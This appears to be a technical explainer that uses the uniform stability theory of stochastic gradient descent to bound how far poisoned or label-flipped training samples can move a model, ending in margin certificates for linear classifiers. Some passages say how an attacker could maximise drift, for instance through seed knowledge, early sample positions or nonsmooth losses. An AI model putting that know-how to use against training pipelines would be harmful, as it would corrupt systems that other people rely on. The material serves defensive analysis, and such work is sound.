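# Uniform stability of stochastic gradient descent as a bound on data poisoning

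## What do uniform stability and data poisoning have in common?

A learning algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one training sample with another barely changes the resulting model's loss on any input. In a data poisoning attack, someone plants samples in a training set to change the resulting model. Both subjects concern how much a trained model changes when a small part of its training data changes. Learning theorists first derived limits on this change for reasons unrelated to attackers, but the limits still hold when an attacker picks the changed samples. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which with its variants underlies most of modern machine learning, the limits are short formulas involving the number of samples, the step sizes and a few constants of the loss.

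### Training by stochastic gradient descent

A training sample z is one item of the data a model learns from, such as an email with the label "spam" or "not spam". The model is a vector w of numbers, called its parameters. A loss function f(w; z) measures how badly the model with parameters w does on z. Training on a set S of n samples means searching for parameters with a low average loss over S (the training error), in the hope that the average loss on fresh samples from the same source (the test error) will also be low.

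SGD works on one sample at a time. At step t it picks a sample z_i and applies the update

w ← w − α_t ∇f(w; z_i)

The gradient ∇f(w; z_i) points in the direction in which the loss on z_i rises fastest. SGD moves the parameters in the opposite direction, scales the move by the step size α_t, and stops after T steps. Each update uses only the sample that SGD picked, so a planted sample directly affects the model only at the steps where SGD picks it, although later updates start from the parameters it changed.

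SGD commonly picks samples in one of two ways. Sampling with replacement draws one of the n samples independently and uniformly at random at every step. Over T steps, a given sample is drawn T/n times on average, and the probability that n draws in a row miss it is about 37%. The alternative is to shuffle the samples and cycle through them in that order, so that each pass uses every sample, including a planted one, exactly once, and P passes take T = Pn steps. The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reports that shuffling gives better results in practice. The stability bounds in *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016), the starting point for most work on the stability of SGD, hold for both schemes.

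How far a push can move the parameters depends on the shape of the loss as a function of w. Four properties of the loss matter, and each must hold for every sample z and all parameter vectors u and v.

| Property | Condition | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, with constant L | ‖∇f(u)‖ ≤ L | A slope that never gets steeper than L, so one sample can move the parameters by at most α_t L in one step |
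| Smooth, with constant β | ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ | A surface without kinks, whose slope changes gradually |
| Convex | f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ | A bowl, perhaps with a flat bottom, which lies above all its tangents |
| Strongly convex, with constant γ | f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ + (γ/2)‖u − v‖² | A bowl that curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point |

A loss can have some of these properties without the others. The hinge loss of support vector machines is convex but has a kink, so it is not β-smooth for any β. Adding the L2 penalty (γ/2)‖w‖² to any convex loss makes it strongly convex with constant γ. The losses of deep networks are generally not convex.

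### What the attacker may do

The attacker replaces up to k of the n samples in a clean training set with samples of their choice, where k is the poisoning budget. The attacker may know the whole training set, the loss and the algorithm, but the learner does not know which samples are planted. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses this model with the budget written as a fraction of the training set. It traces variants of the model back to the "malicious noise" that Leslie Valiant studied in 1985 and the "nasty noise" of Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz in 2002.

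Real attackers often cannot alter existing data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore let the attacker only add points, because systems constantly collect new reviews and user feedback, whereas altering stored data would first require breaking into the system. Insertion can be treated as replacement if the comparison dataset has the same size. If k of the n samples in the final training set are planted, that set differs in k places from the one the learner would have had if genuine samples had filled those places. Comparing it with the n − k clean samples alone is not a case of replacement, because the two datasets differ in size.

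In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of some training samples but not their inputs. Each flipped sample is a replaced sample, so a bound on the effect of replacement also bounds the effect of flipping, though perhaps loosely. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training samples that carry a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and later gives the trained model inputs with the same trigger. Planting these samples is also replacement, and the triggered inputs are test points, so a bound that holds for every test point covers them. However, the bound compares the poisoned model with the clean model on the same triggered input, so it gives little assurance if the clean model would also have misjudged that input.

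### Uniform stability and parameter drift

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced uniform stability for deterministic algorithms, defining it by removing a sample rather than replacing one. An algorithm has uniform stability ε if, for every training set, every position i in it and every test point z, deleting the i-th sample changes the model's loss on z by at most ε. (The paper uses β for this number, but here β stands for smoothness.) Replacing a sample means deleting the old one and inserting the new one, so it changes the loss by at most 2ε. The paper also defined weaker notions, such as hypothesis stability, which averages the change over random training sets and test points. Such an average would be of little use against an attacker, who can aim for the rare bad case.

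SGD is not deterministic, since it picks its samples at random. Hardt and colleagues adapted the definition to randomised algorithms, with replacement in place of removal. Write A(S) for the parameters that the algorithm A returns on the dataset S. Then A is ε-uniformly stable if, for all datasets S and S′ of size n that differ in at most one sample, and for all test points z,

E_A[ f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z) ] ≤ ε

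where E_A is the average over the algorithm's own random choices and over nothing else.

The definition fixes the two datasets and the test point, all as bad as possible, before averaging over the algorithm's randomness. Because the inequality holds for every combination of S, S′ and z, the attacker may look at the test point before deciding which sample to swap, but may not look at the random choices. Suppose an algorithm picks one of its n training samples at random and bases its whole model on that one, with a loss between 0 and 1. Swapping a sample matters only if the algorithm picks it, so the average loss changes by at most 1/n and the algorithm counts as very stable. An attacker who knew which sample it was going to pick could change the loss by 1 with a single swap. There are stricter definitions. For example, Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient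 Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, prove bounds that hold with high probability over the algorithm's random choices and not only on average.

Proofs about SGD usually track the parameters rather than the loss directly. If SGD runs on S and on S′ from the same initial parameters and with the same sequence of positions i, the runs differ only where the datasets differ. The distance between the resulting parameters, ‖A(S) − A(S′)‖, is the parameter drift. Its largest average value over all pairs of datasets that differ in one sample is called uniform argument stability. Bassily and colleagues note that earlier proofs used the notion implicitly and that Liu and colleagues first defined it explicitly in 2017.

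Sharing the sampling order between the runs costs nothing. The average difference in loss equals the difference of two averages, each of which depends on one run alone, so the proof may pair up the runs in whatever way is convenient. Without the pairing, two runs on identical data would already end in different places. Since the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space, a limit on drift becomes a limit on loss, and the three quantities line up, as Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, set out:

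expected gap between training and test error ≤ uniform stability ≤ L × parameter drift

### From generalisation to poisoning

The theory was developed to bound the left end of that chain, the gap between training and test error. A model can do well on its training set by memorising it, and the gap measures how far this has happened. Established bounds depended on the richness of the whole class of models the algorithm could choose from, measured for instance by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input according to the closest training samples. Its class has infinite VC dimension, so this approach gives no useful bound, yet the classifier is very stable because each training sample affects only the inputs near it. Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted bounds that depend on how the algorithm searches the class rather than on the size of the class.

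Uniform stability implies a small gap between expected training error and expected test error. Let S be a training set, let z′ be a fresh sample from the same source, and let S′ be S with one sample z_i replaced by z′. Since z_i and z′ come from the same source and play the same role in their training sets, the average loss on z_i of the model trained on S equals the average loss on z′ of the model trained on S′. This average is the expected training error. The expected test error is the average loss on z′ of the model trained on S, since z′ is not in S. The gap is therefore the average difference between the two models' losses on z′. Uniform stability bounds every such difference because the two training sets differ in only one sample.

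The generalisation argument needs much less than uniform stability. The replacement z′ is an ordinary random sample, and an average over such samples is enough. Hardt and Recht show that the expected generalisation gap equals this average exactly. Uniform stability covers the worst replacement, in the worst dataset, at the worst test point. It is convenient for generalisation because it is often easier to prove, but a bound on poisoning needs the worst case because the attacker chooses z′.

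Shin and Park study full-batch gradient descent, which averages the gradient over all n samples at each step, on parameters that the computer rounds to a fixed grid. For data that can take only two values, the expected generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The uniform stability does not shrink at all in their worst case, because swapping one sample changes which way the parameters round at every step, and the runs with and without the swap move steadily apart. Such a learner can generalise well even though a single planted sample changes its model substantially.

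Bousquet and Elisseeff came close to reading stability as robustness to an attacker. They took their approach from sensitivity analysis, which they described as aiming to design systems that are robust to noise in their inputs, but said they would concentrate on the randomness of sampling instead. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, remarked in passing that one can see stability as robustness to weak "attacks" that change one training example. In a University of Illinois master's thesis, *Provable stability defenses for targeted data poisoning*, Vijitbenjaronk (2020) gave an early explicit statement of the idea, proposing algorithmic stability as a sufficient condition for robustness to poisoning and deriving upper bounds on what an attack can achieve against a stable algorithm.

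Hanneke and colleagues later made a similar connection using prediction stability, a stricter notion that concerns changes in the predicted label and under which the attacker may alter a given fraction of the training set after seeing the test point. By contrast, *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) derives uniform stability bounds for distributed training under data poisoning, but uses them to bound the generalisation gap rather than the effect of the poisoning.

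### An example: the average of n numbers

Suppose the training set consists of n numbers between −1 and 1, and the model is their average, w. An attacker replaces k of them with other numbers in the same range. Each replacement changes the sum by at most 2, so the average moves by at most 2k/n. If at least k of the original numbers are −1, the attacker can reach this limit by changing k of them to 1. With 1,000 numbers and 10 replacements, the limit is 0.02.

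Averaging numbers is a case of SGD. The loss is f(w; y) = (w − y)²/2, whose gradient is w − y. Hardt and Recht show that if SGD starts from w = 0 and makes one pass through the numbers with step size 1/t at step t, w is always the average of the numbers seen so far. Replacing k of the n numbers therefore causes a parameter drift of at most 2k/n after a full pass, whatever order the numbers come in. As long as w and y both lie between −1 and 1, the gradient is at most 2 in size, so L = 2 and the loss at any test point changes by at most 4k/n. Replacing 10 of 1,000 numbers changes the loss by at most 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 2.

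The limit depends on the range. If the attacker could submit 1,000,000, a single replacement would move the average of 1,000 numbers by about 1,000. The replacement can be any sample for which L holds, but whoever runs the system has to reject all others, which in this example means numbers outside the range.

Changing one number can move the median much more than the average, even though statisticians value the median for being less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose a dataset has 501 numbers equal to −1 and 500 equal to 1, so that the median is −1. Changing a single −1 to 1 moves the median to 1, across the whole range, while the average moves by about 0.002. If most of the numbers were crowded around the middle, one swap would hardly move the median. But uniform stability takes the maximum over all datasets, so small changes on datasets like that don't make the median uniformly stable.

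## How far can poisoned samples move the parameters when the loss is convex?

When the model is the average of n numbers, replacing k of them moves it by at most 2k/n. Hardt and colleagues proved a similar bound for SGD on any loss that is convex, smooth and Lipschitz. Their proof compares two runs of SGD with the same starting point and sampling order, on datasets that differ in one sample, and bounds how much the distance between their parameters can grow at each step. The same argument works for datasets that differ in k samples.

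Let S be the clean training set and S′ the same set after an attacker has replaced k samples. Let w_t and w′_t be the parameters after t steps of SGD on S and S′, and let δ_t = ‖w_t − w′_t‖ be the drift. The drift is 0 until SGD first picks one of the k positions where the datasets differ.

### Steps on a shared sample

Once the runs have separated, even a clean sample in both datasets can change the distance between them. Both runs apply the same update G(w) = w − α∇f(w; z), but at different points, where the gradients may differ. The expansiveness of G is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two points. If the loss is convex and β-smooth and α ≤ 2/β, the expansiveness is at most 1, so a shared sample cannot move the runs further apart.

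The one-dimensional loss hw²/2 shows why. Its gradient is hw, so the update multiplies w by 1 − αh and the distance between any two points by |1 − αh|. The curvature h is at least 0 by convexity and at most β by smoothness. If α ≤ 2/β, then αh lies between 0 and 2, and the factor |1 − αh| is at most 1. The update therefore can't move the two runs further apart, even if both overshoot the minimum.

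For a general convex loss, the proof starts by expanding the square of the new distance between two points u and v:

‖G(u) − G(v)‖² = ‖u − v‖² − 2α⟨∇f(u) − ∇f(v), u − v⟩ + α²‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖²

The middle term brings the points together and the last term drives them apart. For a convex, β-smooth loss, the inner product in the middle term is at least ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖²/β, a standard property called co-coercivity. Substituting it gives

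‖G(u) − G(v)‖² ≤ ‖u − v‖² − α(2/β − α)‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖²

When α ≤ 2/β, the subtracted term is not negative, so the distance cannot grow.

The argument fails for step sizes α > 2/β, because on a loss with curvature β such a step multiplies distances by αβ − 1, which is more than 1. If αβ = 2.1, each shared sample can stretch the drift by a factor of 1.1, and 100 of them can stretch it nearly 14,000-fold. A single planted sample would then only have to separate the runs slightly, and the clean samples would amplify that separation. SGD is unstable at such step sizes even without poisoning, because on the loss βw²/2 the distance from w to the minimum also grows by a factor of 1.1 per step.

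### Steps on a planted sample

When SGD picks a position where the datasets differ, one run uses the original sample z and the other uses the planted sample z′. Each run moves by at most α_t L, so

δ_{t+1} ≤ δ_t + 2α_t L

This inequality holds without convexity or smoothness, so the attacker can plant a sample whose loss has any shape, provided its gradient norm never exceeds L. Only the losses on the clean samples that both runs share must be convex and smooth.

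There is also a finer version. Imagine that both runs first take a step on z, which does not increase the distance between them. Then swap z for z′ in the second run, which shifts that run by α_t times the difference between the two gradients at the same point. A planted sample therefore adds at most

α_t ‖∇f(w′_t; z) − ∇f(w′_t; z′)‖

to the drift. This is never more than 2α_t L and can be much less. For the average of n numbers, L is 2, so the cruder inequality allows 4α_t. But the gradients w − y and w − y′ differ by only |y − y′|, which is at most 2, and the finer version recovers the correct limit of 2k/n.

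### The bound for k samples

Adding up the steps, the final drift is at most 2L times the sum of the step sizes at those steps where SGD picked a planted sample. Whether SGD samples with replacement or shuffles at random, each step has a probability of k/n of picking one. On average, therefore,

E[δ_T] ≤ (2Lk/n) Σ α_t

where the sum runs over all T steps. Under shuffling, the picks at different steps are not independent, but the average of a sum does not depend on independence. With k = 1, this is the bound of Hardt and colleagues, and multiplying it by L gives their result for uniform stability, (2L²/n) Σ α_t.

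Replacing the samples one at a time gives the same factor of k. This produces a chain of k + 1 datasets, each differing from the next in one sample, and by the triangle inequality the total drift is at most the sum of the k individual drifts. The argument works for any algorithm with a bound on the drift from one replacement, even if nobody has analysed it for more than one.

A simpler argument already gives a limit. In T steps, SGD can travel at most L Σ α_t from its starting point, so two runs with the same start can end at most 2L Σ α_t apart, whatever data they use. The stability bound is exactly k/n of this distance, or 1% of it if the attacker controls 1% of the samples. The theorem is therefore rather modest, since it only limits planted samples to their proportional share of the maximum distance.

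With a constant step size, averaging the parameters over the whole run instead of keeping the final ones roughly halves the bound on expected drift, because the bound grows linearly from 0 over the run. Hardt and colleagues prove this for one replaced sample.

### Unlucky seeds and attackers who know the seed

The bound on the average leaves room for unlucky runs, and for an attacker who knows the random seed from which the computer generates the sampling order. With a constant step size, shuffling closes this gap. P passes contain exactly kP steps on planted samples, so

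δ_T ≤ 2αLkP

for every seed. The attacker can know the order in advance and still not exceed this limit. It makes no difference whether the system shuffles once or again before every pass.

Sampling with replacement gives no such guarantee. Suppose n = 10,000 and T = 50,000. SGD then picks any given sample 5 times on average, but in about 3% of runs it picks that sample 10 times or more, which at least doubles the limit on the drift. An attacker who knew the seed could replace the sample that SGD would pick most often. SGD typically picks that sample about 15 times, so replacing it alone could have about three times the average effect.

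### Logistic regression with 10,000 samples

Logistic regression predicts a label y, either −1 or 1, from the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, where x is the input. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)). Its gradient is shorter than ‖x‖ and its curvature is at most ‖x‖²/4. If the system rescales every input to length 1, then L = 1 and β = 1/4, so the theory allows step sizes up to 8.

With n = 10,000, α = 0.01 and P = 5, training takes 50,000 steps. The drift is at most 2 × 0.01 × 1 × 5 = 0.1 per poisoned sample, so ten poisoned samples can move the parameters by at most 1, and a hundred by at most 10. The path-length argument gives a much looser bound of 1,000 on the distance between the two runs' final parameters.

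The actual drift is probably smaller than the limit of 0.1, which assumes that both the planted sample and the sample it replaced have gradients of length 1 at every step. A logistic gradient gets that long only when the model is confidently wrong about the sample. Clean samples that the model fits well have gradients close to 0, so replacing one of them can move the parameters by only about half the limit.

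For label flipping, the finer version of the planted step gives a limit half as large. The gradients of the original sample (x, y) and the flipped sample (x, −y) point in opposite directions along x, and at any given w their lengths add up to ‖x‖. The gradients therefore differ by 1 instead of 2, and a flipped label causes a drift of at most 0.05.

Rescaling the inputs matters a lot. If they had length 30, L would be 30 and β would be 225. The largest allowed step would then be 2/225, or about 0.0089, so the theorem would not cover an α of 0.01. The effect of a drift of 0.1 on the model's predictions depends on the model's margins.

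### A loss that reaches the limit

A linear loss attains this bound exactly, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Jin and Yu, 2018) gives the example for full-batch gradient descent. Suppose every clean sample has loss Lw and the attacker replaces one with a sample whose loss is −Lw. The average gradient falls from L to L(n − 2)/n, so the clean and poisoned runs move apart by 2αL/n at every step and are 2αLT/n apart after T steps.

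The example carries over to SGD. A step on a shared sample moves both runs by −αL and leaves the distance between them unchanged, while a step on a planted sample moves one run by −αL and the other by +αL, which adds 2αL to the distance. The planted steps always separate the runs in the same direction, so they never cancel. The drift is therefore exactly 2αL times the number of steps on planted samples, and every inequality in the proof holds with equality.

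A linear loss is an odd one to train on, since it has no minimum and SGD would keep decreasing it forever. But the logistic loss is almost linear on samples the model gets badly wrong. A planted sample whose label contradicts the rest of the data may stay in that region throughout training, and its gradient is then close to its maximum size on every pass. The real drift is usually smaller than the bound because of the clean samples. Many of them lie where the loss curves, and each step on one of these brings the two runs slightly closer together in the direction of that sample's input. A linear loss has no curvature, so steps on clean samples don't reduce the drift.

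Momentum, which many practical versions of SGD use, increases the drift. In the heavy-ball method, each step also repeats a fraction m of the previous one. On a linear loss, a push of 2αL is therefore followed by pushes of 2αLm, 2αLm² and so on. The total approaches 2αL/(1 − m), which is ten times the original push when m = 0.9. For quadratic losses and full-batch updates, Chen and colleagues prove a stability bound of 4αL²T/((1 − √m)n), which at m = 0.9 is about 39 times the bound without momentum. Their bound for Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which converges faster, grows with T² rather than with T.

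### Why more clean data may not help

With a constant step size α and a fixed number of passes P, the bound (2Lk/n) Σ α_t does not shrink as the dataset grows, because doubling n also doubles the number of steps T. The n cancels, leaving 2αLkP. If the training set in the logistic regression example grew from 10,000 samples to 10 million, the limit would still be 0.1 per poisoned sample. SGD would still use each poisoned sample five times at the same step size, and without curvature the additional clean samples would do nothing to reverse its effect.

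If an attacker controls a fixed fraction of the data, the bound grows with the dataset, because k grows in proportion to n. With 1% of the samples planted, the bound rises from 10 at n = 10,000 to 10,000 at n = 10 million.

The bound shrinks as n grows if the step size shrinks too. Bassily and colleagues describe a step size proportional to 1/√n as the standard choice for a single pass. With α = 1/√n and five passes, the bound is 0.1 per poisoned sample at n = 10,000 and 0.01 at n = 1,000,000.

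Step sizes that decrease during training tighten the bound further. *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent* (London, 2017) considers steps of at most c/t, whose sum is at most c(ln T + 1). The expected drift is then at most 2Lck(ln T + 1)/n, which falls almost as fast as 1/n. In the logistic regression example with c = 1, this bound would be about 0.0024 per poisoned sample.

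This guarantee is weaker than it looks because it is an average, and the limit varies widely with a planted sample's position. The first step has size 1 and the last has size 1/50,000. A planted sample that comes first can separate the runs by up to 2 in one step, more than 800 times the average limit. An attacker who knew or could influence the order would target the early positions. A constant step size allows a larger average drift, but the limit is the same at every position.

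Shrinking the steps also leaves the training error higher. A learner that takes no steps is perfectly stable but learns nothing. Chen and colleagues prove that this tradeoff is unavoidable. Over the class of convex, smooth losses on a bounded region, an iterative algorithm's worst-case uniform stability and its worst-case distance from the lowest training error add up to at least a constant divided by √n.

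### Strongly convex losses

If the loss curves upwards everywhere, each step on a clean sample brings the runs closer together, and the effect of past planted samples fades. The easiest case to analyse is a convex, β-smooth loss f with an added L2 penalty of (γ/2)‖w‖². The penalty adds γw to the gradient, so the update becomes

G(w) = (1 − αγ)w − α∇f(w) = (1 − αγ)(w − α′∇f(w)), where α′ = α/(1 − αγ)

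The second bracket is an ordinary gradient step on f with a slightly larger step size. If α′ ≤ 2/β, that step does not increase the distance between two parameter vectors, and the factor in front then multiplies that distance by 1 − αγ. Hardt and colleagues prove the same contraction for every strongly convex loss if α ≤ 1/β, where β is now the smoothness constant of the whole loss, including any penalty.

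Each step thus removes a fraction αγ of the drift, and with probability k/n it adds up to 2αL:

E[δ_{t+1}] ≤ (1 − αγ)E[δ_t] + 2αLk/n

The drift stops growing once the fraction removed equals the average amount added, that is, when αγ E[δ] = 2αLk/n. The step size cancels, and the expected drift never exceeds

2Lk/(γn)

The limit also no longer depends on the number of steps T, so training for longer does not help the attacker. It does depend on n again. With k fixed, more clean data reduces the limit in proportion, because each additional clean sample shrinks the drift further. If the attacker instead controls a fixed fraction of the data, the limit is the same for any dataset size.

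The result extends beyond SGD because the minimum of the training loss is itself stable. Let F and F′ be the average losses over S and S′, and let w* and w′* be their minimisers. The gradient of F′ is zero at w′*, and F differs from F′ in only k of its n terms, so the gradient of F at w′* has norm at most 2Lk/n. Strong convexity makes this norm at least γ times the distance between w′* and w*, so the two minimisers are at most 2Lk/(γn) apart, the same limit as for SGD. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (Charles and Papailiopoulos, 2017) uses similar reasoning to show that any algorithm that converges on a strongly convex loss has a uniform stability of order L²/(γn), plus a term for how far from the minimum the algorithm stopped. Gradient descent and several other common methods therefore offer roughly the same protection.

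### Projection

A strongly convex loss cannot be Lipschitz over the whole parameter space, because its gradient grows at least in proportion to the distance from the minimum and eventually exceeds any fixed L. Hardt and colleagues therefore confine the parameters to a bounded convex region and define L as the largest gradient norm inside it. After every step, SGD projects the parameters to the nearest point in the region. Because the region is convex, this projection never increases the distance between two points, so the rest of the proof still holds.

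With L2 regularisation, projecting the parameters onto a ball of radius √(2/γ) around the origin does not exclude the minimiser w* of the penalised training loss, provided the unpenalised loss is never negative and is at most 1 at w = 0. Under these conditions (γ/2)‖w*‖² ≤ 1, since otherwise w = 0 would have a lower penalised loss, and so ‖w*‖ ≤ √(2/γ).

The logistic loss at w = 0 is ln 2, or about 0.69, so this applies to the running example. With γ = 0.01, the radius is about 14.1. The penalty adds at most 0.01 × 14.1 to the gradient's norm, which raises L from 1 to about 1.14. The expected drift is then at most 2 × 1.14/(0.01 × 10,000), or about 0.023, per poisoned sample, compared with 0.1 without regularisation.

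With an L2 penalty, the finer version of the planted step limits the drift without the projection. The penalty adds the same γw to the gradients of the original and planted samples, so it cancels in their difference. The drift is therefore at most 2/(γn), or 0.02, using L = 1 for the unpenalised loss. Converting this into a limit on the penalised loss still requires a bounded region.

### The order of the samples under regularisation

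The limit of 2Lk/(γn) is again an average over the sampling order. A planted sample that SGD picks at the last step contributes the full 2αL, because no later steps shrink its effect. In the example, αγ = 0.0001, and a pass of 10,000 steps reduces an earlier contribution to about 37% of its size. In the worst order, a planted sample comes last in all five passes and could cause a drift of up to 0.036, compared with the average limit of 0.023.

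Decreasing step sizes remove even this dependence on the order. London uses α_t = 1/(γt + β). A planted sample at step t adds at most 2L/(γt + β) to the drift, and the later steps multiply this by

(γt + β)/(γT + β)

The product is 2L/(γT + β) for every t, because earlier steps are larger but their effects have longer to fade. With shuffling and P passes, the k planted samples contribute kP times this amount, which is less than 2Lk/(γn), so the limit on the average now holds for every seed. Similarly, when SGD computes the average of n numbers, the loss has curvature 1 and the step size is 1/t, so replacing a number has the same effect wherever it comes in the order.

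### What heavier regularisation costs

Raising γ lowers the limit on the drift, but it also pulls the model towards w = 0, where logistic regression assigns probability 1/2 to each class for every input. For the example with n = 10,000, α = 0.01 and five passes, the limits on expected drift per poisoned sample are as follows.

| γ | Radius of the ball | L | Drift after five passes | Drift after any number of passes |
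|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 0.1 | no limit |
| 0.001 | 44.7 | 1.04 | 0.082 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 14.1 | 1.14 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.45 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |

Weak regularisation hardly matters in a short run. At γ = 0.001, five passes end before the contraction has had much effect, so most of the protection comes from stopping early. Regularisation becomes important once αγT is well above 1.

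The penalty can increase the training loss. For any parameter vector u that classifies the data well, the minimiser of the penalised loss has an average unpenalised training loss at most (γ/2)‖u‖² above that of u. If u has length 5, the extra loss is at most 0.125 when γ = 0.01, which may be acceptable. When γ = 0.1, the bound rises to 1.25. The model w = 0, which ignores its input, has a loss of only 0.69, so the bound no longer guarantees a lower loss than that model's. Accuracy may suffer less than the loss, because multiplying w by a positive constant doesn't change any predicted label.

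For the same reason, the last column overstates the gain in security. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the limit on the drift about eightfold, but it also reduces the radius of the ball about threefold. If the parameters shrink as much as the radius does, a smaller drift is enough to change a label, so the improvement is closer to a factor of 2.5.

### Losses with kinks

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩), has its kink at y⟨w, x⟩ = 1. The gradient has length ‖x‖ on one side of the kink and is zero on the other. Suppose two runs have parameters that are very close together but on opposite sides of the kink. If both runs take a step on the same clean sample (x, y), one run's parameters stay where they are and the other's move by α‖x‖, past the first. The parameters end up almost α‖x‖ apart, however close they were before.

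Shared samples can therefore push the runs apart at any step size. Convexity still limits how far, because it makes the inner product ⟨∇f(u) − ∇f(v), u − v⟩ nonnegative. Only the last term in the expansion of the squared distance can then increase it, and that term is at most 4α²L² per shared step. After T such steps, the distance they create is at most 2αL√T, so the bound grows with √T rather than T.

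Bassily and colleagues turned this into a bound for SGD on nonsmooth losses. They state it for one replaced sample, but the lemma behind it allows the two runs to use any two sequences of convex losses, so it covers k replacements too. With shuffling and a constant step size, it gives

δ_T ≤ 2αL√T + 4αLkP

for every order of the samples. The second term is twice the bound for smooth losses. The first term is new and does not depend on k, so a single planted sample is enough to incur all of it. For a support vector machine with inputs of length 1 and the same α, n and P as before, the first term is about 4.5 and the second is 0.2 per poisoned sample. One planted sample could cause a drift of 4.7, whereas the limit for logistic regression was 0.1.

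Bassily and colleagues show that the extra term is unavoidable by constructing a loss for which a drift of order α√T occurs. The loss on each clean sample is max(0, w_1 − ν, …, w_D − ν), where w_1 to w_D are the coordinates of w and ν is a tiny positive number. SGD started at w = 0 on clean data never moves, because the loss is flat there. The attacker replaces one sample with another whose loss is linear with a very small slope. The first step on it moves all D coordinates just above ν. From then on, every clean sample has a nonzero gradient, and each step on one moves a different coordinate by α. After T steps, roughly T coordinates have moved by α each, so the run is about α√T away from the clean run, which is still at the origin. Steps on the planted sample contribute almost none of this distance. The construction needs at least min(T, 1/α²) dimensions, which would be 10,000 in the example.

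One remedy is to take more, smaller steps. Bassily and colleagues show that with T = n² and a suitably small α, SGD reaches the best possible order of test error on nonsmooth convex losses, while the extra drift falls to order 1/√n. But this requires n passes over the data, so a dataset of 10,000 samples would need 100 million steps.

For the hinge loss, a much less drastic remedy is to replace the corner with a piece of parabola that covers a width h of the values of y⟨w, x⟩. With inputs of length 1, the new loss has a curvature of at most 1/h, so it is smooth with β = 1/h, and the condition α ≤ 2/β becomes h ≥ α/2. At α = 0.01, a width of 0.005 is enough. The rounded loss then differs from the hinge by at most 0.0025, but the limit for one poisoned sample falls from 4.7 back to 0.1.

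## What does a bound on parameter drift guarantee about a poisoned model's predictions?

Whether an attacker can get a particular email past a spam filter depends on both the parameter drift and the email's margin, which is the distance between its score and the value at which the predicted label changes. A bound of 0.1 on the drift from one poisoned sample is therefore not enough to determine whether the attack can succeed. For a linear model, a single inequality relates the drift to the margin.

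### Margins in a linear model

A linear classifier computes the score ⟨w, x⟩ for an input x and predicts 1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative, so the margin is |⟨w, x⟩|. If an attack moves the parameters from w to w′, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in the score:

|⟨w′, x⟩ − ⟨w, x⟩| ≤ ‖x‖ ‖w′ − w‖

The two sides are equal when the parameters move along the direction of x. If the margin is larger than ‖x‖ times the bound on the drift, the score cannot reach zero, so the label cannot change. Such a guarantee for a particular input is called a certificate.

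In the logistic regression example (10,000 samples of length 1, step size 0.01, five shuffled passes), the drift is at most 0.1 per poisoned sample for every seed. An input of length 1 with a score of 0.5 therefore keeps its label if the attacker plants four samples, because they can shift the score by at most 0.4. With five samples the limit is 0.5, so the label is no longer guaranteed. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of only about 62%. A prediction at 90% has a score of about 2.2 and keeps its label with up to 21 poisoned samples, and one at 99% keeps its label with up to 45. If the attacker can only flip labels, the drift limit is half as large, and the input with a score of 0.5 keeps its label with up to nine flips.

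The number of poisoned samples a prediction can withstand without changing varies by input, and an average over inputs hides those whose predictions are easiest to change. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize attack evaluations for reporting average success rates over randomly selected targets. A certificate avoids this problem because it applies to one input at a time.

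Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, describe an image of a handwritten 0 that a linear classifier can label as a 4 after an attacker relabels two of several thousand training images. They measure robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the target the attacker's chosen label. They assume nothing about how the victim trains, so SGD might not find that classifier, and the prediction of an SGD-trained model could survive more than two changes. They also prove that computing the exact number is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The margin certificate may be far below the true number, but computing it takes one inner product.

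### From the poisoned model back to the clean one

The defender normally has only the trained model, which may be poisoned, and cannot look up the clean model's score. The trained model's score is enough, because the drift limit bounds the distance between the two models' parameters, and that distance is the same measured from either model. If the trained model's score is 0.5 and the attacker planted at most four samples, the clean parameters lie within 0.4 of the trained ones, so the clean model's score is at least 0.1 and both models predict the same label.

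The drift limit holds for every pair of datasets that differ in at most k samples, including the actual training set and the unknown clean one, so the defender doesn't need to know which samples the attacker planted or what the clean ones looked like. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) similarly compute their guarantees from the corrupted sample, assuming that a clean one lies within the attacker's budget.

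The defender must assume a value for k. Suppose an input has a clean score of 0.1, and an attacker plants four samples that lower the score to −0.3. The defender sees a margin of 0.3 and correctly concludes that two poisoned samples could not flip the prediction. But the attacker planted four, so the certificate does not apply, and the label is wrong.

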